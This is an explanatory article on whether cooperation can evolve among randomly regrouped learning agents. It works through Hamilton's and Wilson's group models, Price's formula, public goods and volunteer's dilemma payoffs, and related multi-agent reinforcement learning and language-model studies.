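# Can cooperation arise among AI agents that are randomly regrouped during training?

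## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers who study the evolution of cooperation try to explain how behaviour that helps others but leaves an individual worse off can arise and persist among competitors. Biologists have worked on the problem since Darwin, and economists and game theorists joined them later. Researchers who train AI systems now encounter it too, because programs that learn side by side from their own rewards can face the same conflict between what benefits the individual and what benefits the group. One branch of the subject deals with groups that form by chance and soon break up.

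A training system might have a pool of 50 AI agents, each a program that chooses its own actions. The system draws five at random to play a simple game in which each agent may contribute 1 point, which is tripled and split equally among the other four. After the game, a learning algorithm adjusts each agent based on what it earned, and the five return to the pool. The system then draws another five, most of whom have probably not just played each other, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Each agent gains 2 points if all five contribute and nothing if none do. Yet any single agent does better by keeping its point, whatever the other four do.

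In 1975 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton analysed nearly the same arrangement, with organisms instead of programs, and concluded that cooperators would die out unless they met each other more often than they would by chance. Whether his conclusion holds for the pool of agents depends on how closely training resembles reproduction, and the resemblance is only partial.

### Two games and two kinds of altruism

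Games of this type are called public goods games. Let n be the group size, c the cost of contributing, and r the factor by which a contribution is multiplied. Agents that contribute to their group are cooperators, and those that do not are defectors. Let q be the share of cooperators in the whole population.

The game above is the others-only version, in which a contribution of c grows to rc and the other n − 1 members split it. In a group with i cooperators, each cooperator nets (i − 1)rc/(n − 1) − c and each defector nets i·rc/(n − 1). Suppose n = 5, c = 1, r = 3, and three of the five cooperate. Each contribution gives every other member 0.75. A cooperator receives 1.5 from the other two cooperators and contributes 1, so it nets 0.5. A defector receives 2.25 from the three cooperators and contributes nothing. With only two players, the others-only game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which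 each player decides whether to pay c so that the other receives rc. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, use the others-only payoffs to restate Hamilton's analysis, adding a baseline of 1 so that nobody's reproductive success can fall below zero.

In the whole-group version, all n members split the total, including those who contributed. If i members contribute, a cooperator nets i·rc/n − c and a defector nets i·rc/n. Each contributor gets back rc/n from its own contribution. With the same numbers, three contributions make 9 points, or 1.8 per member, so cooperators net 0.8 and defectors 1.8. A contributor gets back only 0.6 of the point it put in, so it still loses by contributing. At r = 6 it gets back 1.2, so contributing is profitable.

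| Group of five, three cooperators, c = 1 | Contributor's own return | A cooperator nets | It would net, if it alone stopped paying | A defector nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others-only game, r = 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Whole-group game, r = 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Whole-group game, r = 6 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Contributing is strong altruism when the contributor's own return is smaller than the cost of contributing, as in both games at r = 3. It is weak altruism when that return covers the cost, which happens in the whole-group game once r reaches n. Weak altruism still counts as altruism because defectors earn more than contributors in the same group, 3.6 against 2.6 in the example. Fletcher and Zwick (2004), in *Strong Altruism Can Evolve in Randomly Formed Groups*, similarly describe strong altruism as behaviour with an absolute cost to the altruist.

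Papers define "weakly altruistic" differently. In *Freedom, enforcement, and the social dilemma of strong altruism*, De Silva, Hauert and colleagues (2009) apply the term to cooperation in any whole-group game, because the contributor gets something back. Their definition covers both whole-group rows of the table, although contributing is a net loss in one and a net gain in the other. Fontanari and Santos separate these cases by whether the contributor's return exceeds the cost, which is more useful for predicting what a self-interested learner will do.

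An animal's warning cry comes close to an others-only game, although few real projects exclude their contributors from the benefits. The animals that hear the cry escape, while the caller, which already knew of the danger, only draws attention to itself. Pepper (2000), in *Relatedness in Trait Group Models of Social Evolution*, considers both types common in nature and criticizes biologists for rarely distinguishing them. De Silva and colleagues recount that Toshio Yamagishi chose the others-only game for experiments in 1986 because laboratory groups are small and he wanted to study very large ones, where contributors get back almost nothing from their own contributions. At r = 3 in a group of a thousand, they get back 0.003 of what they contribute.

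### Who meets whom

Random grouping means drawing the members of a group by chance, regardless of how they behave. The resulting groups can still differ widely. If a fifth of a very large population cooperates and groups have five members, about 33% of groups contain no cooperator, 41% contain one, 20% contain two, and roughly one in 3,000 contains only cooperators. Each cooperator gives up c and hands out rc, which raises its group's total by (r − 1)c, so groups with more cooperators have higher totals.

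Two processes therefore pull in opposite directions. Defectors earn more than cooperators inside every mixed group, and the change this causes is called within-group selection. Between-group selection is the change caused by differences in the groups' total success. Darwin saw this conflict in human courage and self-sacrifice but left it unresolved. Hamilton named this open problem as the starting point of the 1975 argument, in a passage that the blog post *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011) reproduces.

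The balance shifts if cooperators tend to meet each other. *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom, 2001) studies populations in which cooperators are more likely than defectors to meet cooperators. Assortment, F, is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector does. Let q again be a fifth. Under random grouping in a very large population, both probabilities are 20%, so F is zero. If cooperators instead meet cooperators 40% of the time and defectors meet them 15% of the time, F is 0.25. In a small pool, random grouping makes F slightly negative because an agent cannot meet itself. With 10 cooperators among 50 agents, 9 of a cooperator's 49 possible co-players are cooperators, compared with 10 of a defector's 49, so F is about −0.02.

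Relatives living near each other are the classic source of assortment, but Hamilton stressed that kinship was "just one way" of getting it. Any process that makes an individual's type predict its companions' type produces assortment, and a training system can contain such a process without anyone having planned it. If several agents in a group run the same network (called shared parameters), a cooperative network plays with copies of itself even when the groups are formed at random.

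Punishment is a different remedy, in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to lower a defector's. In the model of De Silva and colleagues, each punisher loses some payoff for every defector in its group, and each defector loses some for every punisher. This makes defection less attractive without changing who meets whom. It also creates a second dilemma, because cooperators who leave the punishing to others get the benefit without the loss. An agent that merely stops cooperating after others have defected is not punishing in this sense. In a group game, its withdrawal also hurts the remaining cooperators, who lose its contribution along with everyone else. A test of Hamilton's conclusion has to exclude or at least measure both assortment and punishment, because either could account for any cooperation that appears.

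The initial share of cooperators also matters. Origination, the rise of cooperation from a very small share of cooperators, is a harder problem than the survival of cooperation once it is common. If one individual in a hundred cooperates and groups of five form at random, a cooperator has no fellow cooperator in its group about 96% of the time, so cooperators rarely get any advantage they might gain from being grouped together. Fontanari and Santos stress that this difficulty remains even for theories that rely on assortment or punishment. De Silva and colleagues similarly note that several theories explained why an established system of punishment would last, while how such a system emerges long remained an open problem.

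### How a pool of agents trains

An agent here is usually a neural network that takes its observations as input and outputs a probability for each available action. This rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The environment returns a number, called the reward, which may be positive, negative or zero at any moment. An episode is one play of the game by one group and may contain many rounds.

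Training changes the agent's policy. A policy gradient algorithm records the agent's actions and the rewards that followed, then adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by higher reward become more probable. The same agent starts its next episode with a slightly different policy, rather than being replaced by a new agent.

Population-based training adds a slower process that resembles breeding. It trains many agents at once and occasionally replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, combined the two methods at the AI company DeepMind. They kept a pool of 50 agents and ran 500 copies of a game in parallel, each with five agents from the pool. After each 1,000-step episode, the system drew new players. The agents learned by policy gradient throughout. To decide which agents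 to copy, the system used a running average of each agent's score, in which a new episode counted for only a thousandth. A copy inherited the network weights its parent had learned, while settings such as the speed of learning could randomly rise or fall by 20%.

One of the games, Cleanup, is a public goods game played on a map. Agents earn a point for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in a water source away from the orchard, and the dirtier the water, the more slowly apples grow, until none grow at all. Cleaning earns no points and takes time away from picking. A cleaner can benefit from its own work by walking back to pick apples, so Cleanup is closer to the whole-group game than to the others-only one, though no single number in its rules corresponds to r.

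The matchmaker decides which agents play together. Random matchmaking implements random grouping in software by drawing players from the pool with equal probability. Wang and colleagues also built an assortative matchmaker, which ranked agents by recent cooperativeness (in Cleanup, by how many steps of the last episode they had spent cleaning) and grouped agents of similar rank. Their games also included a form of punishment, in which an agent could give up 1 point to "tag" another and make it lose 50. Random matchmaking in these games therefore reproduces only one of Hamilton's conditions.

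### From biology to training

Hamilton arrived at his 1975 model through George Price's formula, which splits evolutionary change into a within-group part and a between-group part. An essay by ProSocial World quotes Hamilton recalling that he had previously thought group selection too "woolly" to be worth a biologist's time. The idea of organisms that scatter at maturity and regroup at random came from an older model by J. B. S. Haldane, according to Khan, in *Innate social aptitudes of man*. To keep the mathematics simple, Hamilton assumed that each individual carried a single copy of the gene in question and reproduced alone.

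The American biologist David Sloan Wilson published a closely related model in January of the same year. In *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976), the thesis that reprints the paper, Wilson observes that most organisms spend nearly all their lives in a small area and travel only during a brief dispersal phase. A caterpillar, for example, stays on one or a few plants, while the butterfly ranges over whole fields. Feeding, competition and predation therefore happen inside small temporary groups, which Wilson named trait-groups, within a much larger breeding population.

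Wang and colleagues applied the prediction to agent training in a paper that first appeared in 2018. They expected no altruism from a population that evolves while its members interact uniformly at random, and they cited a 1981 article by Robert Axelrod and Hamilton for this, not the 1975 model.

Laid side by side, the biological cycle and the training cycle have the same four steps.

| Step | Hamilton's population | A pool of learning agents |
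|---|---|---|
| Group | Individuals settle by chance in groups of n | A matchmaker draws n agents by chance |
| Play | Each member contributes or not, as its inherited type dictates | The agents play an episode, perhaps of many rounds, and may react to one another |
| Reproduce or update | Each group leaves offspring in proportion to its total payoff; members with higher payoffs are likelier to be the parents | An algorithm adjusts each policy from reward; the system may also overwrite weak agents with copies of strong ones |
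| Mix | The offspring enter a common pool and replace their parents | The same agents, now changed, return to the pool |

The largest differences are in the third step. An organism in Hamilton's model never learns what the other behaviour would have earned; its type just leaves more or fewer descendants. A policy gradient agent that contributes only some of the time tries both behaviours, and its update depends on the difference in reward. In the others-only example, that difference is 1 point, between 0.5 and 1.5. A rule that copies whichever group member earned most responds instead to the gap between 0.5 and 2.25. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) treats imitating others and learning from one's own reward as separate families of update rule, and cites studies that mix them. A designer can also choose whether to reward each agent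 for its own score or for its group's.

In the play step, Hamilton's individuals make one choice and disperse, whereas agents in a long episode can remember what their co-players do and respond to it before the group dissolves. The starting point may also differ. Biologists worry about a single mutant among defectors, but in a two-action game, a network with random initial weights will often choose each action about half the time. A pool of such agents starts with plenty of contributing, so the question is whether cooperation survives the first rounds of learning.

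## Why strong altruism declines in random groups

Hamilton's model takes up the first half of "Innate social aptitudes of man", a chapter in Robin Fox's 1975 volume *Biosocial Anthropology*. The second half, which speculates about how evolution might have favoured warfare and xenophobia in humans, shocked some anthropologists. According to *Hamilton on group/kin selection*, the biologist Robert Trivers mocked their reaction by calling the chapter Hamilton's "fascist paper". Later readers have cared more about the mathematics, which takes only a few lines of algebra.

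### One generation, step by step

Each generation starts with a very large population in which a share q cooperates. Individuals form random groups of n, so the number of cooperators per group follows a binomial distribution. The probability that a group contains exactly i cooperators is [n!/(i!(n − i)!)] · qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

Each group then plays the others-only game once. A member's expected number of offspring equals its payoff, which is the baseline of 1 plus its net gain or loss from the game. A group with i cooperators therefore leaves n + ic(r − 1) offspring on average. Fontanari and Santos let the actual number vary randomly around this average and show that, with very many groups, only the average affects the result. Each offspring inherits its type from a single parent in the group, and a member's chance of being that parent equals its share of the group's total payoff. The offspring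 of all groups then enter a common pool, from which the next generation's groups form at random.

In groups of four with r = 5, c = 0.1 and q = 0.5, a contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.1 and raises the others' combined payoff by 0.5, or about 0.17 each. The expected numbers out of every 16 groups are as follows.

| Cooperators in the group | Groups out of 16 | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Offspring per group | Cooperators among the offspring |
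|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 4.4 | 20.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 4.8 | 44.4% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 5.2 | 71.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.40 | – | 5.6 | 100% |

A group of four cooperators leaves 40% more offspring than a group of four defectors. But in every mixed group, cooperators make up a smaller share of the offspring than they did of the parents. The 16 groups together leave 76.8 offspring, 36.8 of them cooperators, so the cooperators' share q falls from 0.5 to about 0.479.

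The general result follows from a cancellation. A group's total payoff determines how many offspring it leaves, and each member's share of them is its own payoff divided by that same total. The total drops out, and every individual leaves offspring in proportion to its own payoff. It is therefore enough to know what an average cooperator and an average defector earn across all groups. Under random grouping, each companion is a cooperator with probability q, regardless of the individual's own type. Both types receive rcq from others on average, and the cooperator also pays c. Cooperators average 1 − c + rcq, defectors 1 + rcq, and the whole population 1 + cq(r − 1). The new share of cooperators is

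q′ = q(1 − c + rcq)/(1 + cq(r − 1)),

and subtracting q gives the change in one generation:

Δq = −cq(1 − q)/(1 + cq(r − 1)).

The factor r appears only in the denominator, so increasing it slows the decline of cooperators but does not reverse it. A larger benefit raises everyone's payoff, which makes the fixed disadvantage of c proportionally smaller. With c = 0.1, cooperators fall from half the population to 1% in just under 50 generations when r = 5 and just under 80 when r = 50. The tenfold increase in the benefit less than doubles the time because r has almost no effect once cooperators are rare. At that stage q′ is close to (1 − c)q, so cooperators lose about a tenth of their remaining share each generation.

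The share of cooperators has only two equilibria, 0 and 1, and the one at 1 is unstable because a single defector can invade a population of cooperators. In the example, the average payoff would be 1.4 if everyone cooperated, but selection reduces it to 1. Fontanari and Santos also corrected Hamilton's expression for the average payoff, which appears in the denominator. With the correction, the share of cooperators still declines, but at a different speed.

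### Why a larger benefit does not help

Groups with more cooperators leave more offspring, and they gain more as r rises, but George Price's formula shows why this never helps cooperators overall. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) describes the formula as an exact identity that holds for any population, however it is divided into groups.

Let qₛ be the share of cooperators in group s, wₛ the average payoff of its members, and Δqₛ the difference between the share of cooperators among its offspring and among its members. Let w̄ be the average payoff in the whole population. Groups contribute offspring in proportion to wₛ, so the new share of cooperators is the average of wₛ(qₛ + Δqₛ) across groups, divided by w̄. Subtracting q and multiplying through by w̄ gives

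w̄Δq = Cov(wₛ, qₛ) + E(wₛΔqₛ).

The covariance measures how strongly a group's output rises with its share of cooperators, which is between-group selection. The remaining term, within-group selection, averages the changes inside groups, weighted by each group's output.

In Hamilton's model, a group's average payoff is 1 + c(r − 1)qₛ. The covariance is therefore c(r − 1) times the variance of qₛ, which for random groups is q(1 − q)/n. Between-group selection contributes

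+c(r − 1)q(1 − q)/n.

Inside a mixed group, every defector earns c + rc/(n − 1) more than every cooperator. It saves the cost, and it also receives a share from every cooperator in the group, whereas a cooperator receives nothing from its own contribution. Multiplying this gap by the average of qₛ(1 − qₛ), which is (n − 1)q(1 − q)/n in random groups, gives the contribution of within-group selection:

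−c(n − 1 + r)q(1 − q)/n.

The effects of between-group and within-group selection add up to −cq(1 − q). In the example, between-group selection contributes +0.025 and within-group selection contributes −0.05, for a net effect of −0.025. Dividing this by the average payoff of 1.2 gives the same fall of about 0.021 found by counting offspring.

Each unit added to r strengthens between-group selection by cq(1 − q)/n and within-group selection by the same amount. The extra benefit makes cooperative groups more productive, but it goes to a cooperator's companions, who are also its competitors. At r = 50, the contributions in the example are about +0.306 and −0.331, far larger than before, but the net is still −0.025. Group size has no net effect either. Smaller groups differ more from one another, which strengthens between-group selection, but each defector in a smaller group also gets a larger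 share of every contribution.

As Frank explains, Price's formula gives the change over one generation but not always the information needed to calculate the next. Under Hamilton's assumption of complete mixing, knowing q is enough, because the variance between groups is again q(1 − q)/n after every generation. If groups lasted for several generations, their differences would carry over and the calculation would have to track them too.

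Some theorists doubt that Price's formula is useful. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* observes that the literature on the formula borrows regression coefficients from statistics without addressing the concerns statisticians have about them. This dispute does not affect the conclusion that cooperators decline in this model, since counting offspring group by group gives the same answer without the formula.

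### What happens if competition within groups is weaker

The cancellation is exact only if within-group selection acts at full strength. Suppose something dampens it, so that differences in payoff inside a group change its composition only a fraction λ as much as in Hamilton's model. Groups still leave offspring in proportion to their totals. When selection is weak, meaning that the game moves payoffs only slightly away from the baseline, the change in q is approximately

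Δq ≈ cq(1 − q)[(r − 1) − λ(n − 1 + r)]/n.

Cooperation then rises whenever

λ < (r − 1)/(r + n − 1).

For n = 4 and r = 5, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. In the example, halving within-group selection changes its contribution from −0.05 to −0.025, which balances the +0.025 from between-group selection. In the game with five players and tripled contributions, the threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29.

Solving the same inequality for r gives r > (1 + λ(n − 1))/(1 − λ). In groups of four with λ = 0.9, cooperation spreads once r exceeds 37. At λ = 0, when all members of a group reproduce equally, any r above 1 is enough, while at λ = 1 no value of r is large enough. Hamilton's finding that the size of the benefit doesn't affect the outcome therefore holds only at λ = 1. If λ is even slightly lower, r matters, although the benefit may have to be very large for cooperation to spread.

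The condition does not contain q, so rare cooperators can spread too. A lone cooperator among defectors raises its group's output, and if competition inside the group is weak enough, the cooperator gets close to an equal share of the extra offspring. Weaker within-group selection can therefore solve the problem of origination without assortment or punishment. Fontanari and Santos, for example, weakened it in Hamilton's model by requiring two different parents for each offspring. In population-based training, λ would depend on how much weight the system gives to agents' own scores relative to their groups' scores when it chooses which agents to copy.

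### How much assortment is enough

Hamilton's own remedy was to let cooperators meet each other more often than by chance. If assortment is F, each companion of a cooperator is itself a cooperator with probability q + F(1 − q), compared with q(1 − F) for a defector's companions. A cooperator therefore receives Frc more from others than a defector does, and it still pays c. The change becomes

w̄Δq = cq(1 − q)(rF − 1),

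so cooperators increase when F is above 1/r. Khan goes through Hamilton's derivation of the same threshold, which uses the formulas for the variance between and within groups. Assortment multiplies the variance between groups by 1 + (n − 1)F and the variance within them by 1 − F. It makes groups differ more from each other and leaves fewer mixed groups in which defectors can exploit cooperators.

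With r = 5, the threshold for assortment is F = 0.2. At F = 0.25, between-group selection in the running example rises from +0.025 to about +0.044 and within-group selection weakens from −0.05 to about −0.038, so the net effect is positive, at about +0.006. The size of the benefit now determines how much assortment cooperators need, whereas under random grouping it could only slow the decline.

This threshold is a version of Hamilton's 1964 rule, under which helping evolves if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the recipient's relatedness to the helper, exceeds the cost to the helper. Relatedness originally meant genes shared through common ancestors. Frank recounts that by 1970 Hamilton had used Price's formula to broaden it to any statistical association between the genes of helper and recipient. The older version is still much better known. Prosocial World found that scientific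 publications cite the 1964 work 15 times as often as the 1975 chapter.

*Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (Frank, 2013) quotes Hamilton's examples of how assortment can arise: altruists may settle together because they are relatives, because they recognize one another, or because the gene for altruism also affects which habitat they prefer. Sharing parameters between agents also creates assortment. Suppose a matchmaker draws two networks at random and lets each control two of the four players in a game. Each player then always shares its network with one of its three companions, so F is 1/3 and cooperation can spread if r is above 3.

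Assortment also complicates the meaning of strong altruism, because above the threshold cooperators do better on average than defectors. Fontanari and Santos point out that if such indirect returns counted, strong altruism could, by definition, never evolve.

In a finite pool of N agents, F is −1/(N − 1) rather than zero, so defectors' average advantage over cooperators grows from c to c(1 + r/(N − 1)). With 50 agents and tripled contributions, this advantage is about 6% larger than in Hamilton's infinite population.

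Negative assortment can even favour spite, which means accepting a loss to inflict a larger one on others. Frank notes that Price and Hamilton reached this conclusion independently. In a pool of 50, an agent that gives up 1 point to make another lose more than 49 ends up ahead of its average rival. In the DeepMind games, an agent that tags another loses 1 point and its target loses 50, which is just above that threshold. Copying agents purely by their scores relative to the pool would therefore give tagging a tiny advantage, even if it never changed anyone's behaviour.

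Chance is a bigger concern in a pool of that size. If 50 agents reproduced as in Hamilton's model, with the payoffs of the running example, q would fall on average by about 0.02 from a starting value of 0.5. Random sampling alone would typically move it by 0.07 or more in either direction. If c were only 0.01, cooperators that started as half the pool would have better than a one-in-three chance of taking over by luck. A single run that ends in cooperation would therefore be weak evidence against Hamilton's result.

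### Wilson's model and a mistaken way out

Wilson derives the same condition differently, by separating a trait's effect on the individual that has it from its effect on each other member of the group, then averaging over all groups. If every group has the same composition, the trait spreads only if it helps its bearer more than it helps each other member. If groups form at random, it spreads whenever it gives its bearer an absolute gain, even if the other members gain much more. If individuals with and without the trait live in separate groups, it spreads whenever it produces a net gain for the group.

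In the others-only game, cooperating lowers the cooperator's own payoff by c, so cooperation fails both when groups have identical compositions and when they form at random. It succeeds for any r above 1 when cooperators and defectors are completely separated. In Hamilton's threshold, F is −1/(n − 1) for identical groups, 0 for random groups and 1 for complete separation.

A drawing in Wilson's paper shows how altruists' share can fall within every group and still rise in the population as a whole. Altruists that give a warning cry make up three quarters of one group and a quarter of another. After predators attack, the altruists' share falls in both groups, to about two thirds in the first, but rises from 50% to 55% across the two groups combined, because many more animals survive where there are more callers.

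This reversal is harder to produce than the drawing suggests. If the groups had four members each and played the others-only game, the overall share of altruists would fall for any value of r. With the same proportions in groups of 20, the share could rise once r passed 4.75, but random grouping would rarely make two groups of that size differ so much, so the reversal needs some other source of variation between groups.

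Wilson thought this extra variation was common in nature, since animals tend to have "patchy" distributions. In one of his examples, female insects arrive at random and each lays a batch of eggs, and the larvae then mix freely within the group. With four females laying ten eggs each, 9 of a larva's 39 companions are its siblings. If offspring inherit their mother's type, F is 9/39, or about 0.23, and strong altruism spreads once r exceeds about 4.3. The extra variation in this example comes from kinship, even though the larvae do not stay beside their siblings.

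Wilson also suggested that variation in the environment could have this effect. Fontanari and Santos describe this as a mistake that Brian Charlesworth corrected in a 1979 note. People can easily confuse uneven numbers of animals with uneven proportions of the two types. A rich patch may hold 40 insects and a poor one four, but if cooperators and defectors settle in the same way, a cooperator's companions are no more likely to cooperate than a defector's. F stays at zero, and cooperators still earn c less on average. The environment can help only if it sorts the types, for instance because cooperators prefer a different habitat, and then the groups are no longer random.

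By 1976, Wilson had conceded in the conclusions of his thesis that the model could not explain any trait that kin selection could not also explain, although it widened the range of situations in which such traits evolve. The model did allow "the routine evolution of weak altruism" without relatives or any other source of assortment.

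## When contributing pays the contributor

Under random grouping, cooperators and defectors have the same companions on average, so contributing spreads if it raises the contributor's own average payoff. It never does in the others-only game, because the contributor receives no share of the benefit it produces. In many other tasks the contributor does receive a share, and if that share is large enough, Hamilton's negative result no longer applies.

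### The whole-group game

A contributor to a whole-group game pays c and gets back rc/n, so its net cost is c(1 − r/n). The change in one generation becomes

Δq = −c(1 − r/n)q(1 − q)/(1 + cq(r − 1)).

Cooperators decline if r is below n and increase from any starting share if r is above n. Fontanari and Santos show that while cooperators are rare, their share is multiplied by 1 − c + rc/n each generation. With n = 5, r = 6 and c = 0.1, their share grows by 2% per generation.

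Defectors still earn c more than cooperators in every mixed group. Cooperators can spread anyway because a cooperator's group has, on average, one more contributor than a defector's group, namely the cooperator itself. At n = 5, r = 6 and c = 1, that extra contribution of 1 returns 1.2 to every member, including the contributor. When cooperators are rare, a typical one is grouped with four defectors and nets 0.2. Those four defectors net 1.2 each, but nearly all other defectors are in groups without a cooperator and net nothing.

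In Price's formula, between-group selection is the same as in the others-only game, +c(r − 1)q(1 − q)/n, but within-group selection is weaker, at −c(n − 1)q(1 − q)/n. Everyone in the group gets an equal share of each contribution, so defectors earn c more than cooperators in the same group, whatever the value of r. Between-group selection is the stronger of the two when r exceeds n.

Group size therefore matters here, although it had no net effect in the others-only game. At r = 6, cooperators spread in groups of five and die out in groups of seven. In an undivided population with a single common pool, r would have to exceed the number of individuals for cooperators to spread. Fontanari and Santos think this contrast explains why Hamilton's and Wilson's models became notorious.

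The sources agree that cooperators win when r exceeds n, but not all would call their contributions altruistic. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, see no social dilemma in this case, since contributing is best for the individual as well as the group. EvoLudo's online tutorial *Public goods games* calls it "by-product mutualism" because selfish individuals contribute for their own gain and help the others incidentally.

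Learning agents may not change their behaviour so sharply at r = n. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) simulated five agents in a whole-group game in which a contribution cost 1 and returned either 0.9 or 1.1 to the contributor. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and favours the action with the higher estimate. At a return of 0.9, agents that learned fast and gave little weight to future rewards still contributed about 85% of the time after 500 rounds. With accurate estimates, the same rule for choosing actions would have led them to contribute only 45% of the time. Mintz and Fu point out that an agent's payoff depended mostly on what the other four did, which probably made the loss of 0.1 hard to detect. The result shows that learners can miss a small net loss, but it is little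 evidence about random regrouping because the five agents always played together.

### Tasks that one volunteer can complete

Benefits are often not proportional to the number of contributions. Suppose a task is finished as soon as one member does it. Every member then gains b, and each volunteer loses c, even if its effort was not needed. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

An individual's volunteering makes a difference only if none of the other n − 1 members volunteers. In random groups this has probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, so volunteers' average advantage over defectors is

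b(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ − c.

The advantage is zero when the share of volunteers is

q = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)).

With n = 4 and c/b = 0.2, the equilibrium share of volunteers is about 0.415. Below that share, volunteers earn more than defectors on average and become more common. Above it, they earn less and become rarer, so the mixture is stable. Volunteering can easily start among defectors because a lone volunteer gains b − c. Defectors still do better than volunteers in every mixed group, but they get nothing in groups where nobody volunteers.

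At equilibrium, about 12% of groups of four have no volunteer. The average payoff is 0.8b, the same as if all four members always volunteered, and less than the 0.95b they would average by taking turns. In groups of 20, only 8% of individuals volunteer, and 18% of groups have no volunteer.

Cooperation increases somewhat when volunteers split the cost, as in the n-person snowdrift game, named after drivers who must clear a blocked road. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (Fontanari and Santos, 2024) shows that in random groups of fixed size, this game has a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors whenever b exceeds c. With four players and c/b = 0.2, about 56% cooperate. In large groups, the share of cooperators shrinks in proportion to 1/n, leaving about 2.7 per group, compared with 1.6 when each volunteer bears the full cost.

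In the same paper's model, individuals can also join and leave groups, so they are sometimes alone. A lone individual has nobody to rely on, and under some conditions this eliminates defectors entirely. The same reasoning applies to the volunteer's dilemma. If agents face the task alone in a fraction c/b of their episodes and cannot tell how many companions they have, they do better by volunteering at every q below 1. In the example, one solo episode in five would be enough.

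### Tasks that need several contributors

If a task needs two of four members, a contribution makes a difference only when exactly one of the other three contributes. This has probability 3q(1 − q)², and the average advantage of contributing is

3bq(1 − q)² − c.

At c/b = 0.2, the advantage is negative when q is below about 8%, positive between 8% and 69%, and negative again above 69%. Cooperators that start below 8% die out because they rarely find a partner. If they start above 8%, they settle near 69%, because beyond that point contributions are too often unnecessary. The same calculation for other thresholds gives the following results.

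| Contributors needed, out of four | Cooperators die out if they start below | Otherwise they settle at | Groups that then succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 42% | 88% |
| 2 | 8% | 69% | 91% |
| 3 | 31% | 92% | 97% |
| 4 | 58% | 100% | 100% |

Cooperation is thus harder to start when a task needs more contributors, but more of it lasts once it is common. A single mutant can establish volunteering when one volunteer is enough. When the task needs all four group members, cooperation has to begin as the majority behaviour, but then no defector can invade.

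Agents that begin by contributing about half the time would start on the favourable side of the line for thresholds of two and three, but on the unfavourable side for four. These lines are less exact in small pools. In a pool of 50, 8% is only four agents, so a few cooperators could pass that line by chance.

In the two-of-four game, cooperators die out from any starting share if the cost c is more than about 44% of b, because the probability 3q(1 − q)² never exceeds 4/9. Archetti and Scheuring describe a similar three-player game in which, once a rise in cost has wiped out cooperation, lowering the cost again does not restore it, because a population of defectors is also stable at the lower cost.

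They argue that such games are the normal case in biology. For instance, the benefit of an enzyme that a microbe releases usually levels off as the enzyme's concentration rises. They knew of no strictly proportional public good outside laboratory experiments. They therefore warn against treating a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors as evidence of assortment.

The argument requires c, what a contributor gives up, to be small relative to the benefit b, especially in large groups, where a single contribution seldom decides the outcome. If half the members must contribute, c has to be below about 18% of b in a group of 20 and below 2.5% in a group of 1,000. This does not contradict Hamilton, because a decisive contribution in these games also benefits the contributor.

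### Learning agents and language models in these games

Some experimental evidence fits the prediction of two stable outcomes. In *Multi-agent reinforcement learning in the all-or-nothing public goods game on networks*, Meylahn (2024) studied agents whose task succeeds only if everyone contributes, and found that they end up in either lasting contribution or lasting defection. These agents play with fixed neighbours, which could affect which outcome they reach.

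A test of language models shows that the cooperative outcome can be fragile. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one model to work in teams on other tasks, then tested them in a stag hunt, in which each of eight agents either joined a hunt that needed six or took a guaranteed 4 tokens. During training, the share that joined fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds out of three fell from 2.97 to 1.47. If agents had chosen independently at 56%, only about 24% of rounds would have succeeded, but about half did. This suggests that groups tended towards either mostly joining or mostly staying out, as the theory predicts. Agents that stayed out reasoned that too few others might join, and rarely cited self-interest. Nobody could free-ride in this game, because those who stayed out received only their own tokens. The agents had not trained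 on the game, so the decline reflects a change in their general caution.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) directly compared several games. It tested seven families of language models at three stages: after initial training on text, after fine-tuning on example responses, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played together for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. The table gives the range of average cooperation rates across four payoff settings.

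| Game | Initial training only | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others-only game | 53–54% | 13–16% | 9–12% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 70–81% | 42–52% | 34–46% |
| Threshold project, or a sure payoff for staying out | 86–87% | 72–81% | 70–85% |

At every stage, models cooperated least where a contribution returned nothing and most where it could bring a return without any risk of free-riding. But the exact equilibrium predicted their behavior poorly. When volunteering cost 87.5% of the benefit, the formula gives at most 12.5% volunteers in a group of any size, yet the models volunteered between 34% and 70% of the time. They were not learning from their payoffs through training, and they stayed with the same partners, so there was little reason to expect them to reach the equilibrium for random groups.

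### How to classify a training task

A designer can test whether contributing raises an agent's own reward by changing that agent's contribution while holding the other agents' actions fixed. The designer has to repeat the test for each possible number of other contributors, because contributing may raise the agent's reward for some numbers and lower it for others.

| Contributing raises the agent's own reward | Prediction for random groups |
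|---|---|
| Never | Cooperators die out |
| Always | Cooperators take over from any starting share |
| Only when few others contribute | A stable mixture, which rare cooperators can start |
| Only when an intermediate number contribute | Rare cooperators die out; a large enough share can settle into a stable mixture |
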